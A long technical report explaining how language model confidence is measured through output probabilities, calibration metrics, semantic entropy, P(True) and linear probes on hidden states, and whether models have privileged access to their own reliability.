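# Do a language model's output probabilities and activation probes give it access to its own reliability?

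## How a model's internal confidence can be read, and five questions about it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, but researchers can often use the numbers inside the network to tell which answers are wrong, better than chance though far from perfectly. This work is called confidence estimation or uncertainty quantification. Its main practical use is to pick out the answers that a person should check before anyone acts on them.

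People often summarize such results by saying that the model "knows when it is wrong". This can mean that someone with the right tools can predict the model's errors, or that the model itself can use the information, for instance to hedge or decline to answer. This report calls the second ability self-access. There is plenty of evidence about what observers can do, but how much of it carries over to the model is disputed.

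### From a prompt to a probability

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward step works on each position separately, and both add their results to the running list. The list at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, or activation. For example, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 13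 million hidden-state numbers.

After its last layer, the network rescales the hidden state of the last position and multiplies it by a matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this readout as softmax(W · LN(h)), where h is the final hidden state, LN is the rescaling and W is the matrix.

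Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the vocabulary holds only three tokens: "Canberra" with a logit of 4, "Sydney" with 2 and "The" with 1. Raising e to each logit gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each number by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three changes nothing. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 widens the differences and raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.98 without changing the order of the tokens.

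The 0.84 is the probability of a next token, not the probability that Canberra is the capital. The 0.04 on "The" does not reflect doubt about geography, since a reply that opens with "The" may well continue "capital is Canberra". Conversely, a mistake that many people make in writing can have a high probability because it is a likely continuation. Whether these probabilities track the truth of answers is therefore an empirical question.

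*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65, and the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, even when each token is highly probable. Researchers often correct for length by taking a root, here the cube root, which gives 0.87. So even a "raw" confidence figure depends on which tokens someone chose to count and how to combine them.

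Once the model has computed the distribution, a separate routine picks a token from it, appends that token to the text, and the computation runs again. The next step receives the token but not the 0.84. Attention can still read the hidden states from every layer but the last at earlier positions, so much of the information behind the figure remains available to later computation, though the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will be used.

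Outsiders can see this probability only if the model's operator makes it available. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that could then return the logarithm of each output token's probability (about −0.17 for our 0.84), along with those of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had no access to logits or hidden states when they tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could get both from models with public weights. Most of the detailed evidence about internal signals therefore comes from open models, which tend to be smaller.

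The most direct way to read a model's confidence is from its token probabilities. Researchers also sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ in meaning (semantic entropy), or ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability it assigns to "True" (P(True)). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorts dozens of variants into families, with a separate group for methods that use the model's hidden states instead of its output.

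### What a probe is

People can't interpret a hidden state by looking at it, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version to study what individual layers of a network contribute, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard account of the method. To study correctness, a researcher asks the model many questions with known answers. For each question, she stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and token and marks the model's answer right or wrong. She then trains the probe to predict that mark from the hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The researcher judges the probe by how well it performs on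 questions she kept out of the training and, as later experiments show, on suitable controls.

The "right" and "wrong" labels used to train a probe come from the researcher's answer key. The probe's weights sit in a separate program, and fitting them doesn't change the model's parameters. Unless an engineer feeds the probe's score back into the model, the model produces the same text with or without the probe. Training a good probe therefore gives its owner information about the model without giving the model any new information.

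### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two different ways, and the literature has a measure for each.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them (75%) are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

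A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence scores don't help identify its errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Because every answer gets the same score, the scores can't be used to find the 30% that are wrong.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The AUROC is the share of such bets you would win. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, there are four pairs to compare. The 0.9 is higher than both incorrect scores, while the 0.6 is higher than the 0.2 but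 lower than the 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If two correct answers score 0.99 and 0.98 and two wrong ones score 0.97 and 0.96, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one and the AUROC is 1. Yet the average confidence is 97.5%, and only half the answers are right. Real models show a milder version of this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that confidence scores from several open models separated right from wrong answers well but had high calibration error. It attributes the error to distributions that had become too sharp, much as doubling the logits sharpened the distribution in the "Canberra" example.

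Judging confidence signals by calibration error alone can also favor the less informative one. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions. The confidence that the models stated in words had a calibration error of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers, but only because it stayed close to the average accuracy and so did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, penalizes that fault as well as poor calibration. On this measure, agreement among samples had the lower, and therefore better, score (0.147 against 0.171).

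For questions of fact, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROCs cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding a model's least confident answers until its error rate falls from 25% to 5% also discards 52% of its correct answers. Even at 0.85, the loss is about 28%. AUROCs in this range show that a signal exists, but it is much too weak for an observer to filter out a model's errors without losing many correct answers.

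### Five questions

An AUROC of 0.8 also leaves open whose information the score carries, and what follows for the model. It helps to put the matter as five questions:

1. Is information about correctness present in the model?
2. Does the model hold any such information that outsiders lack?
3. Does the model use it?
4. Can the model report it as a fact about itself?
5. Does anyone stand behind the statement?

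Answering yes to one of the five questions does not imply a yes to the next. For example, a doctor might give a confident diagnosis while researchers record the doctor's brain activity and use a classifier to predict when she is about to get a diagnosis wrong.

The case is invented, but it closely resembles published findings. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, a classifier used recordings from people doing a monitoring task on a screen to predict their misses about 1,160 milliseconds before the time of response. It also worked for someone whose data it had not been trained on, using a threshold set on other participants. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants diagnosed a series of lesions and rated their confidence out of 10. Their average confidence was 7.2 on a lesion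 that 70% of them diagnosed correctly, and only slightly lower, at 6.3, on one that 35% diagnosed correctly.

If the team's classifier works, the doctor's brain activity contains information about whether she is correct, but that information may also be available from outside. A nurse who knows that the doctor is at the end of a double shift, and that this illness is often mistaken for another, might predict the same mistakes without a scanner. Similarly, in *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an outside model on answers from seven language models, and it predicted the correctness of further answers from those models with an AUROC of 0.862, without access to their logits, weights or hidden states. An internal reading is evidence of privileged access, meaning better access than an outsider can get with comparable effort, only if it predicts correctness better than outside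 predictors like these.

Even if the scan does beat the nurse, the signal may make no difference to what the doctor does. She may order no second test and look no longer at the X-ray. Neuroscientists have argued for years over the inference from "we can decode it" to "the brain represents it", which Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call the "decoder's dictum" in *Decoding the Brain*. There is a serious argument for it, since a linear classifier does roughly what a single downstream neuron could do, so whatever it extracts is in a form that the brain could use. But this doesn't show that the brain does use it. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful decoder might classify images from recordings of the retina, which wouldn't mean that the retina's function is to classify images. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* traces the mistake to not stating who receives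 the information: researchers receive it themselves, then attribute it to the cortex.

Probe results can be misread in the same way. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed that the original model uses the information a probe finds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing or altering it and checking whether the output changes.

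A model may also use its internal confidence without being able to report it. The doctor may spend longer on exactly the cases she will get wrong and still be unable to tell anyone that she is unsure. Or she may say "about 80%" when asked, because that is what doctors say about cases of this type. She would then be describing medicine, and her answer would stay the same if her own state were different. A language model has read a vast number of such statements. Its stated confidence counts as a report on itself only if it depends on the internal state in question. Barez and colleagues conclude that models' privileged access to their own internals in general is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

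Finally, even if the doctor could measure her own errors perfectly and truthfully say that she gets one in five of these cases wrong, the patient would still ask why she thinks it is this illness, and would expect her to withdraw the diagnosis if the biopsy contradicted it. Philosophers call this commitment, meaning that a speaker who asserts something becomes answerable for it and owes reasons when challenged. Measuring her errors more accurately would not create this commitment. The question refers to "anyone" because the party answerable for a model's output need not be the model. It may be a hospital or a company that passes the output on.

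Answering yes or no to one of the five questions does not settle the others. For example, our doctor can commit to a diagnosis even if no scan predicts her errors, and a model can make good use of information that every outsider also has.

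## Measurements of the model's output probabilities

An outsider can start to assess the reliability of a model's answers from its outputs, without access to its hidden states. The usual measures of confidence are the log-probability of the answer, P(True) and semantic entropy. All three can help predict errors, but factors unrelated to correctness also affect them.

### The log-probability of an answer

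The simplest measure is the probability of the model's whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Long products get too small for a computer to store accurately, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each. Their product is about 0.000014, and the sum of their logarithms is −11.16. An answer of two such words has a probability of 0.64, about 45,000 times higher, even though each word is equally predictable. Ranking answers by this measure therefore tends to favor shorter ones.

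Averaging the logarithms, which amounts to taking the root described earlier, gives both answers a score of 0.8. But the average can be high even when the one word that matters has a low probability. Suppose a model names the wrong city in a ten-token sentence, giving the city a probability of 0.3 and each of the other nine tokens 0.99. The sentence's average is still 0.88.

A reply's probability also depends on how many other ways there are to say the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these replies have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the model names Paris at least 90% of the time, even though no single reply has a probability above 0.4.

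Much of the evidence on calibration comes from multiple-choice questions, which avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter. They test a narrower ability, though, because a model can compare the given options without being able to judge whether any of them is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) found that large models were well calibrated when they could see lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration, even in the largest model.

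### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also used output probabilities to assess open-ended answers. The model first answers a question. The researchers then put the question and answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model gives to "(A)" is called P(True). Because "(A)" stands for the whole answer being correct, the answer's length and phrasing no longer enter the calculation directly.

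Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, with trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. They report that adding examples improved its calibration much more than its AUROC. The largest model's answers were correct much more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

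P(True) is a graded form of self-judgement, but to measure it, researchers ask the model a question about the world. Whether George Washington is the right answer doesn't depend on who proposed him, and researchers can use the same prompt to have a model grade someone else's answer. A good P(True) therefore shows that the model can assess answers. To show that it has special information about its own answers, researchers would have to compare it with other graders.

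### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed grouping answers in this way in 2023, and the name semantic entropy is now associated mainly with a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues. The researcher samples a number of answers, puts those that mean the same into one group, and computes the entropy of the groups:

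H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and the natural logarithm gives the entropy in units called nats. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The three terms are 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25, 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.32 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats. For ten samples, the entropy can range from 0, when all the answers agree, to 2.30, when they all have different meanings.

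The formula doesn't account for which group of answers is correct. Groups of 7, 2 and 1 give 0.80 nats whichever group is correct, and ten identical answers give 0 whether they are right or wrong. High entropy can also be misleading. Kadavath and colleagues mention the request to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that named a different one each time would have the maximum entropy, even though all its answers would be correct.

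Entropy can't be calibrated directly because it isn't a probability. Nakkiran and colleagues instead use the largest group's share of the answers, 0.7 in our example, and call it semantic confidence. If a model is calibrated in this sense, its most common answer is correct on 70% of the questions where that answer has a 70% share.

Both measures require someone to run the model under test repeatedly and compare its answers. Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to group the answers for most of their non-mathematical questions. In ordinary use, a model produces one answer rather than ten. Its operator can easily measure how much repeated samples agree, but that agreement isn't an input to the model's computation unless someone puts the samples into the prompt, as Kadavath and colleagues did.

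### Why a token distribution is not a distribution over truth

As the Canberra example showed, next-token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both the facts and the wording. Semantic entropy removes much of the uncertainty about wording, and multiple-choice formats remove most of it. The remaining uncertainty still depends on settings unrelated to the facts.

One of these is temperature, which the software divides all the logits by before it applies the softmax. The 0.84 on "Canberra" is the probability at the standard temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and gives the 0.98 from the earlier example, while 2.5 gives 0.57. The model's computation up to the logits is the same in all three cases. Keeling and Street make a similar point about top-p sampling, in which the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. With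 p close to 0, nearly every sample is the same, and semantic entropy drops to almost 0 on any question.

P(True) can also depend on who appears to have given the answer, not only on the prompt's wording. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured P(True) for six open-weight chat models on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They presented the same question and proposed answer in two ways, once with the answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and once with it in the user's turn. P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, and the gap ranged from 7 points in the larger Qwen3 model to 31 in the smaller Gemma 3. Because the answer was the same in both turns, these gaps don't reflect its correctness.

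### Calibration before and after post-training

A newly trained language model, called a base model, only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually combines instruction tuning, which trains the model on example replies, with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that pass a check.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. On a subset of MMLU, it plotted the probability that the model gave each option against how often that option was correct. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, and the post-trained model's points lay much further from it. The report's text gives no error figures for either version. Calibration also differs a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023)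 found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have since measured the change in six open models. They compared the base version of each model with the instruction-tuned version, which they ran both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that users normally get. The table gives the expected calibration error on MMLU, computed over all four options of each question.

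| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and the calibration error by 13.1. The chat format added another 2.7 points of error. Calibration got worse in every model, but by such different amounts that one model's figure is a poor guide to another's.

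P(True) also got worse. The researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, only one of which was correct. Gemma 3 4B's error rose from 0.02 in the base version to 0.65 in chat format, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.03 to 0.11. A model that called every option true with complete certainty would have an error of 0.75, so the tuned Gemma model must have been close to doing that.

Training with human feedback may remove little information from a model's output probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that an early assistant trained this way seemed badly miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the options, so most of the damage in that model was to the scale of the probabilities, and an observer could undo it. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might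 do damage that no temperature could fix.

#### A proposed explanation

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models are calibrated. During pre-training, a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. Suppose that on a set of questions with two possible answers, a model gives 70% to the answer it rates more likely, and that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% on all these questions would reduce the loss to 0.673. This improvement is easy, so one would expect training to have made it already.

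But the model produces one token at a time, so to move probability from one answer to another, it has to adjust the probabilities of its first words according to where they are likely to lead. To do that, it must compute some estimate of which answer it will end up giving before it produces the first word. The theory therefore predicts good calibration where such an estimate is easy to learn. It neither predicts nor rules out good calibration where the model has to reason its way to the answer first, or where reinforcement learning has replaced the pre-training loss. The researchers proved that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left to make. For the other steps of the argument, they proved only weaker claims.

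They tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models from four families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, and each was sampled 50 times. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Small ones did about as well as large ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice tasks. Many post-trained models were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse replies) contributes to this. The base version and one tuned only on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a third that had also been through preference training was significantly worse.

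Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on math problems. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

In a further experiment, the researchers attached a small trainable adapter to Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict, from a math question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The easier this distribution was to predict, the better calibrated the model was. The adapter's training didn't use the correct answers.

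If the theory is right, a base model contains a forecast of its own answer and uses it when it sets the probabilities of its first words. That would be a limited form of self-access. But the forecast carries information about correctness only because pre-training has linked the two, and the experiments suggest that some kinds of post-training weaken that link.

#### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so researchers must choose when to measure their confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of math problems. The first learned from a stronger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning). The second wrote its own solutions and received token-by-token corrections from the stronger model (on-policy distillation). The third received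 a reward whenever its final answer was right (reinforcement learning).

The confidence figure at each position is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the k most probable next tokens, not the probability of an answer. It is high when one token is much more probable than the rest, because the others then have very small probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. For the three tokens in the Canberra example it is 1.84, and doubling the logits raises it to 3.35.

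This figure, taken before any reasoning, predicted whether the starting model would solve a problem (that is, whether its most common answer among many attempts would be correct) with an average AUROC of 0.594 over four sets of math problems. On-policy distillation raised the AUROC to 0.644, supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.526, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.320. On MATH500, the largest of the four sets, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.255, so it was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail. A score that far below 0.5 is still informative, because an observer who noticed the pattern could reverse the ranking and get 0.745. One possible reason for the low scores is that the first token mostly reflects how a solution begins, and a model may have a fixed opening for some kinds of problem, whether or not it can solve them.

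After the reasoning, the order of the models was different. The researchers averaged the confidence figure over each complete solution, kept the top 10% and took the most common answer among those. For the model trained with reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy to 62.8%, from 57.4% with a vote among all its solutions. For the other two reasoning models, it lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Li and colleagues also found that the distilled model's confidence was useful early in a solution but could become misleading later, with wrong solutions showing more confidence than right ones. Whether token probabilities in a reasoning model track correctness therefore depends on the training and on where in the text someone reads them, and an observer needs labeled examples to find out whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers.

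#### Commercial models

There is much less evidence on the largest commercial models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), a study of systems that pass hard questions from a cheap model to a better one, reports that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Because those answers all have the same confidence, an observer can't use it to decide which of them to check first. With a correction fitted to labeled data, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 4.8% on every benchmark in the study. The observer applies that correction, which, like a probe, doesn't change the model.

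Newer models have replaced both. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Are these numbers the model's degrees of belief?

Researchers often call all these figures the model's confidence. Philosophers use the word credence for a degree of belief in a proposition, such as being 80% sure that it will rain. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They also argue that language models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods may fail to measure them even if they exist.

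Keeling and Street base their case for the first claim on researchers' stated aims. For example, Kadavath and colleagues want to train honest systems, and well-calibrated numbers aren't enough for that purpose, because a model could produce them by imitating a well-calibrated person. This argument fits research on honesty better than it fits much of the engineering work. Someone who uses a confidence figure to route questions between models, or to choose among 50 solutions, needs the figure to predict errors, whether or not it is a belief. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions, but the claim now looks too general.

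Some papers also switch from one sense to the other. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines "internal certainty" as a probability that comes from the model's internal computations. However, the researchers measure it by asking the model to output an uncertainty score, which they then rescale on a validation set.

Keeling and Street's second claim is cautious enough to be hard to fault. They take credences to be real states that help cause behavior, and they accept that these states could exist in silicon as well as in neurons. The best argument that models have credences would be that credences explain what models can do, but statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Researchers can also predict the truth of a statement from a model's hidden states, but this isn't enough to show that the model has credences.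 The predictions would work just as well if the model had desires about the world that were stronger for true propositions than for false ones.

The third claim bears most directly on output probabilities. Turning the probability of a word into a credence in a proposition requires a rule, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. Suppose that a model, asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "Absolutely" 0.05, "Probably" 0.25, "No" 0.10 and irrelevant tokens the remaining 0.05. The simplest rule uses the probability of "Yes", 0.55. That is arbitrary, since "Absolutely" means the same here, and adding it gives 0.60. But the "yes" and "no" answers then add up to only 0.70, so one might divide by that total and get 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. This leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way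 to combine a 25% chance of saying "Probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also change the probabilities, and there is no rule for choosing which wording to trust.

P(True) prompts avoid some of this by offering only two options. Their wording still affects the results, and the 15.8-point gap between a model's "own" answers and a user's is a large example.

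Keeling and Street are more open to inferring credences from the spread of sampled answers, provided that the temperature is 1, the value normally used in training, and that the sampling method doesn't distort the distribution. But they lack an account of why credences should show up in that spread. A theory that Nakkiran and colleagues published a year later provides part of one. It explains why the probabilities of a base model's answers should match how often those answers are correct. It doesn't show that the answers reflect beliefs, and it doesn't cover models trained with reinforcement learning.

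The strongest reason to regard an output probability as the model's own is that it affects what the model outputs. Changing the 0.84 on "Canberra" would change how often the model gives that answer, whereas deleting a probe's score would leave the output unchanged. Credences are supposed to influence behavior in this way. In a base model the probability is also calibrated, and it changes with the text in the prompt. Someone who thinks of beliefs in terms of what they do could reasonably ask whether a credence requires anything more.

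One reply is that the probability affects too little of the model's behavior to count as a credence. A person who is 84% sure that Canberra is the capital will use that belief when she books a flight or corrects a friend, as well as when she answers a quiz question. The model's 0.84 affects only the choice of one token at one position in one text. The next prompt on the same subject produces a new distribution, which may not agree with the first. A defender can answer that people's judgments also shift with the wording of a question, and that each distribution may be an imperfect expression of a single underlying state. If so, the credence is that underlying state, and the output probability is only evidence of it.

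Reinforcement learning creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose a model's information supports Canberra at 60% and Sydney at 40%, and its training rewards only correct answers. The model is rewarded in 60% of cases if it always answers Canberra, but in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% if it gives the two answers in proportion to their support. Training therefore pushes the probability of "Canberra" toward 1, even though the evidence for it hasn't improved. Similarly, a doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and has to name one will name the likelier illness every time, but this doesn't show that she is certain. After such training, the model's output probability looks more like a decision about what to answer than a degree of belief.

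This also weakens the case for a temperature of 1. In the assistant that Kadavath and colleagues tested, the probabilities matched the frequency of correct answers only at a temperature of about 2.5. The output probabilities fit two descriptions equally well. The model's real credences could be the ones at 1, which would make it badly overconfident, or the ones at 2.5, which would mean that post-training taught it to answer more decisively than its information warrants.

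## Experiments with probes on hidden states

A model computes its output probabilities from the last layer's hidden state at the latest token, and this step can discard information. A probe can read any layer at any position, so researchers use probes to look for information about correctness that doesn't reach the output. They disagree about how much there is.

### Building a correctness probe

A correctness probe learns from the contrast between a model's right and wrong answers, so the researcher needs questions that produce many of both. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) also avoided multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess counts as a correct answer.

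The model then answers every question, usually with sampling turned off so that it always picks the most probable token. The researcher can grade the answers by matching text or with a second language model, and also needs a rule for refusals. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) excluded refusals, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as wrong.

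Next, the researcher chooses a layer and a token position, and the position strongly affects how well the probe works. Many earlier studies read the last token of a reply, which may have little to do with the answer. Orgad and colleagues instead read the exact answer tokens, meaning those whose replacement would change whether the reply is correct. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". They tested this with the model Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A probe on the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the last token of the reply and 0.76 for the end of the question, before the model had written anything. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) extends the idea to the tokens of the question. In a question about the capital of South Carolina, the exact tokens might be "South Carolina"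 and "capital".

The probe itself is usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Suppose h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the fitted weights were (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), and b was −0.1. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.0, which gives p = 0.73.

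To fit the probe, a program looks for the w and b that minimize

L = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to what actually happened. The second part penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights could fit a few thousand examples through coincidences.

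Finally, the researcher must decide which questions to keep for testing. A random split is often too easy because it can put one wording of a question, such as what the capital of Connecticut is, in the training set and another wording in the test set. The probe can then do well just by recognizing the question. Careful researchers therefore hold out whole groups, such as every question on one topic. They also choose the layer without looking at the test questions, since picking the layer with the best test score overstates the probe's accuracy.

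### Early probes for truth

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by taking a property from another row of the same table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They recorded a model's hidden states as it read each sentence, then trained a small neural network on the states from five topics to tell true sentences from false ones and tested it on the sixth.

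The classifier's average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, at the best of the five layers Azaria and Mitchell tried, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give about 50%. A classifier of the same design reached only 54% when it used sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true. Asking OPT directly whether a sentence was true, with a few labeled examples in the prompt, also gave 54%. OPT tended to assign a higher probability to "true" than to "false" regardless of the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell corrected for this by comparing the ratio of the two probabilities for each sentence with the average ratio, but the accuracy stayed close to chance.

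Their classifier needed labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. It then looks for a linear probe whose scores for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, minimize

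[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes giving 0.5 to everything. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. However, the models often favored one answer over the other. When Burns and colleagues moved the cutoff so that half the answers came out each way, the models' accuracy rose to 67.2%. This correction, which needs no access to hidden states, closed about half of the gap. A logistic regression trained with labels on the same hidden states reached 83.7%.

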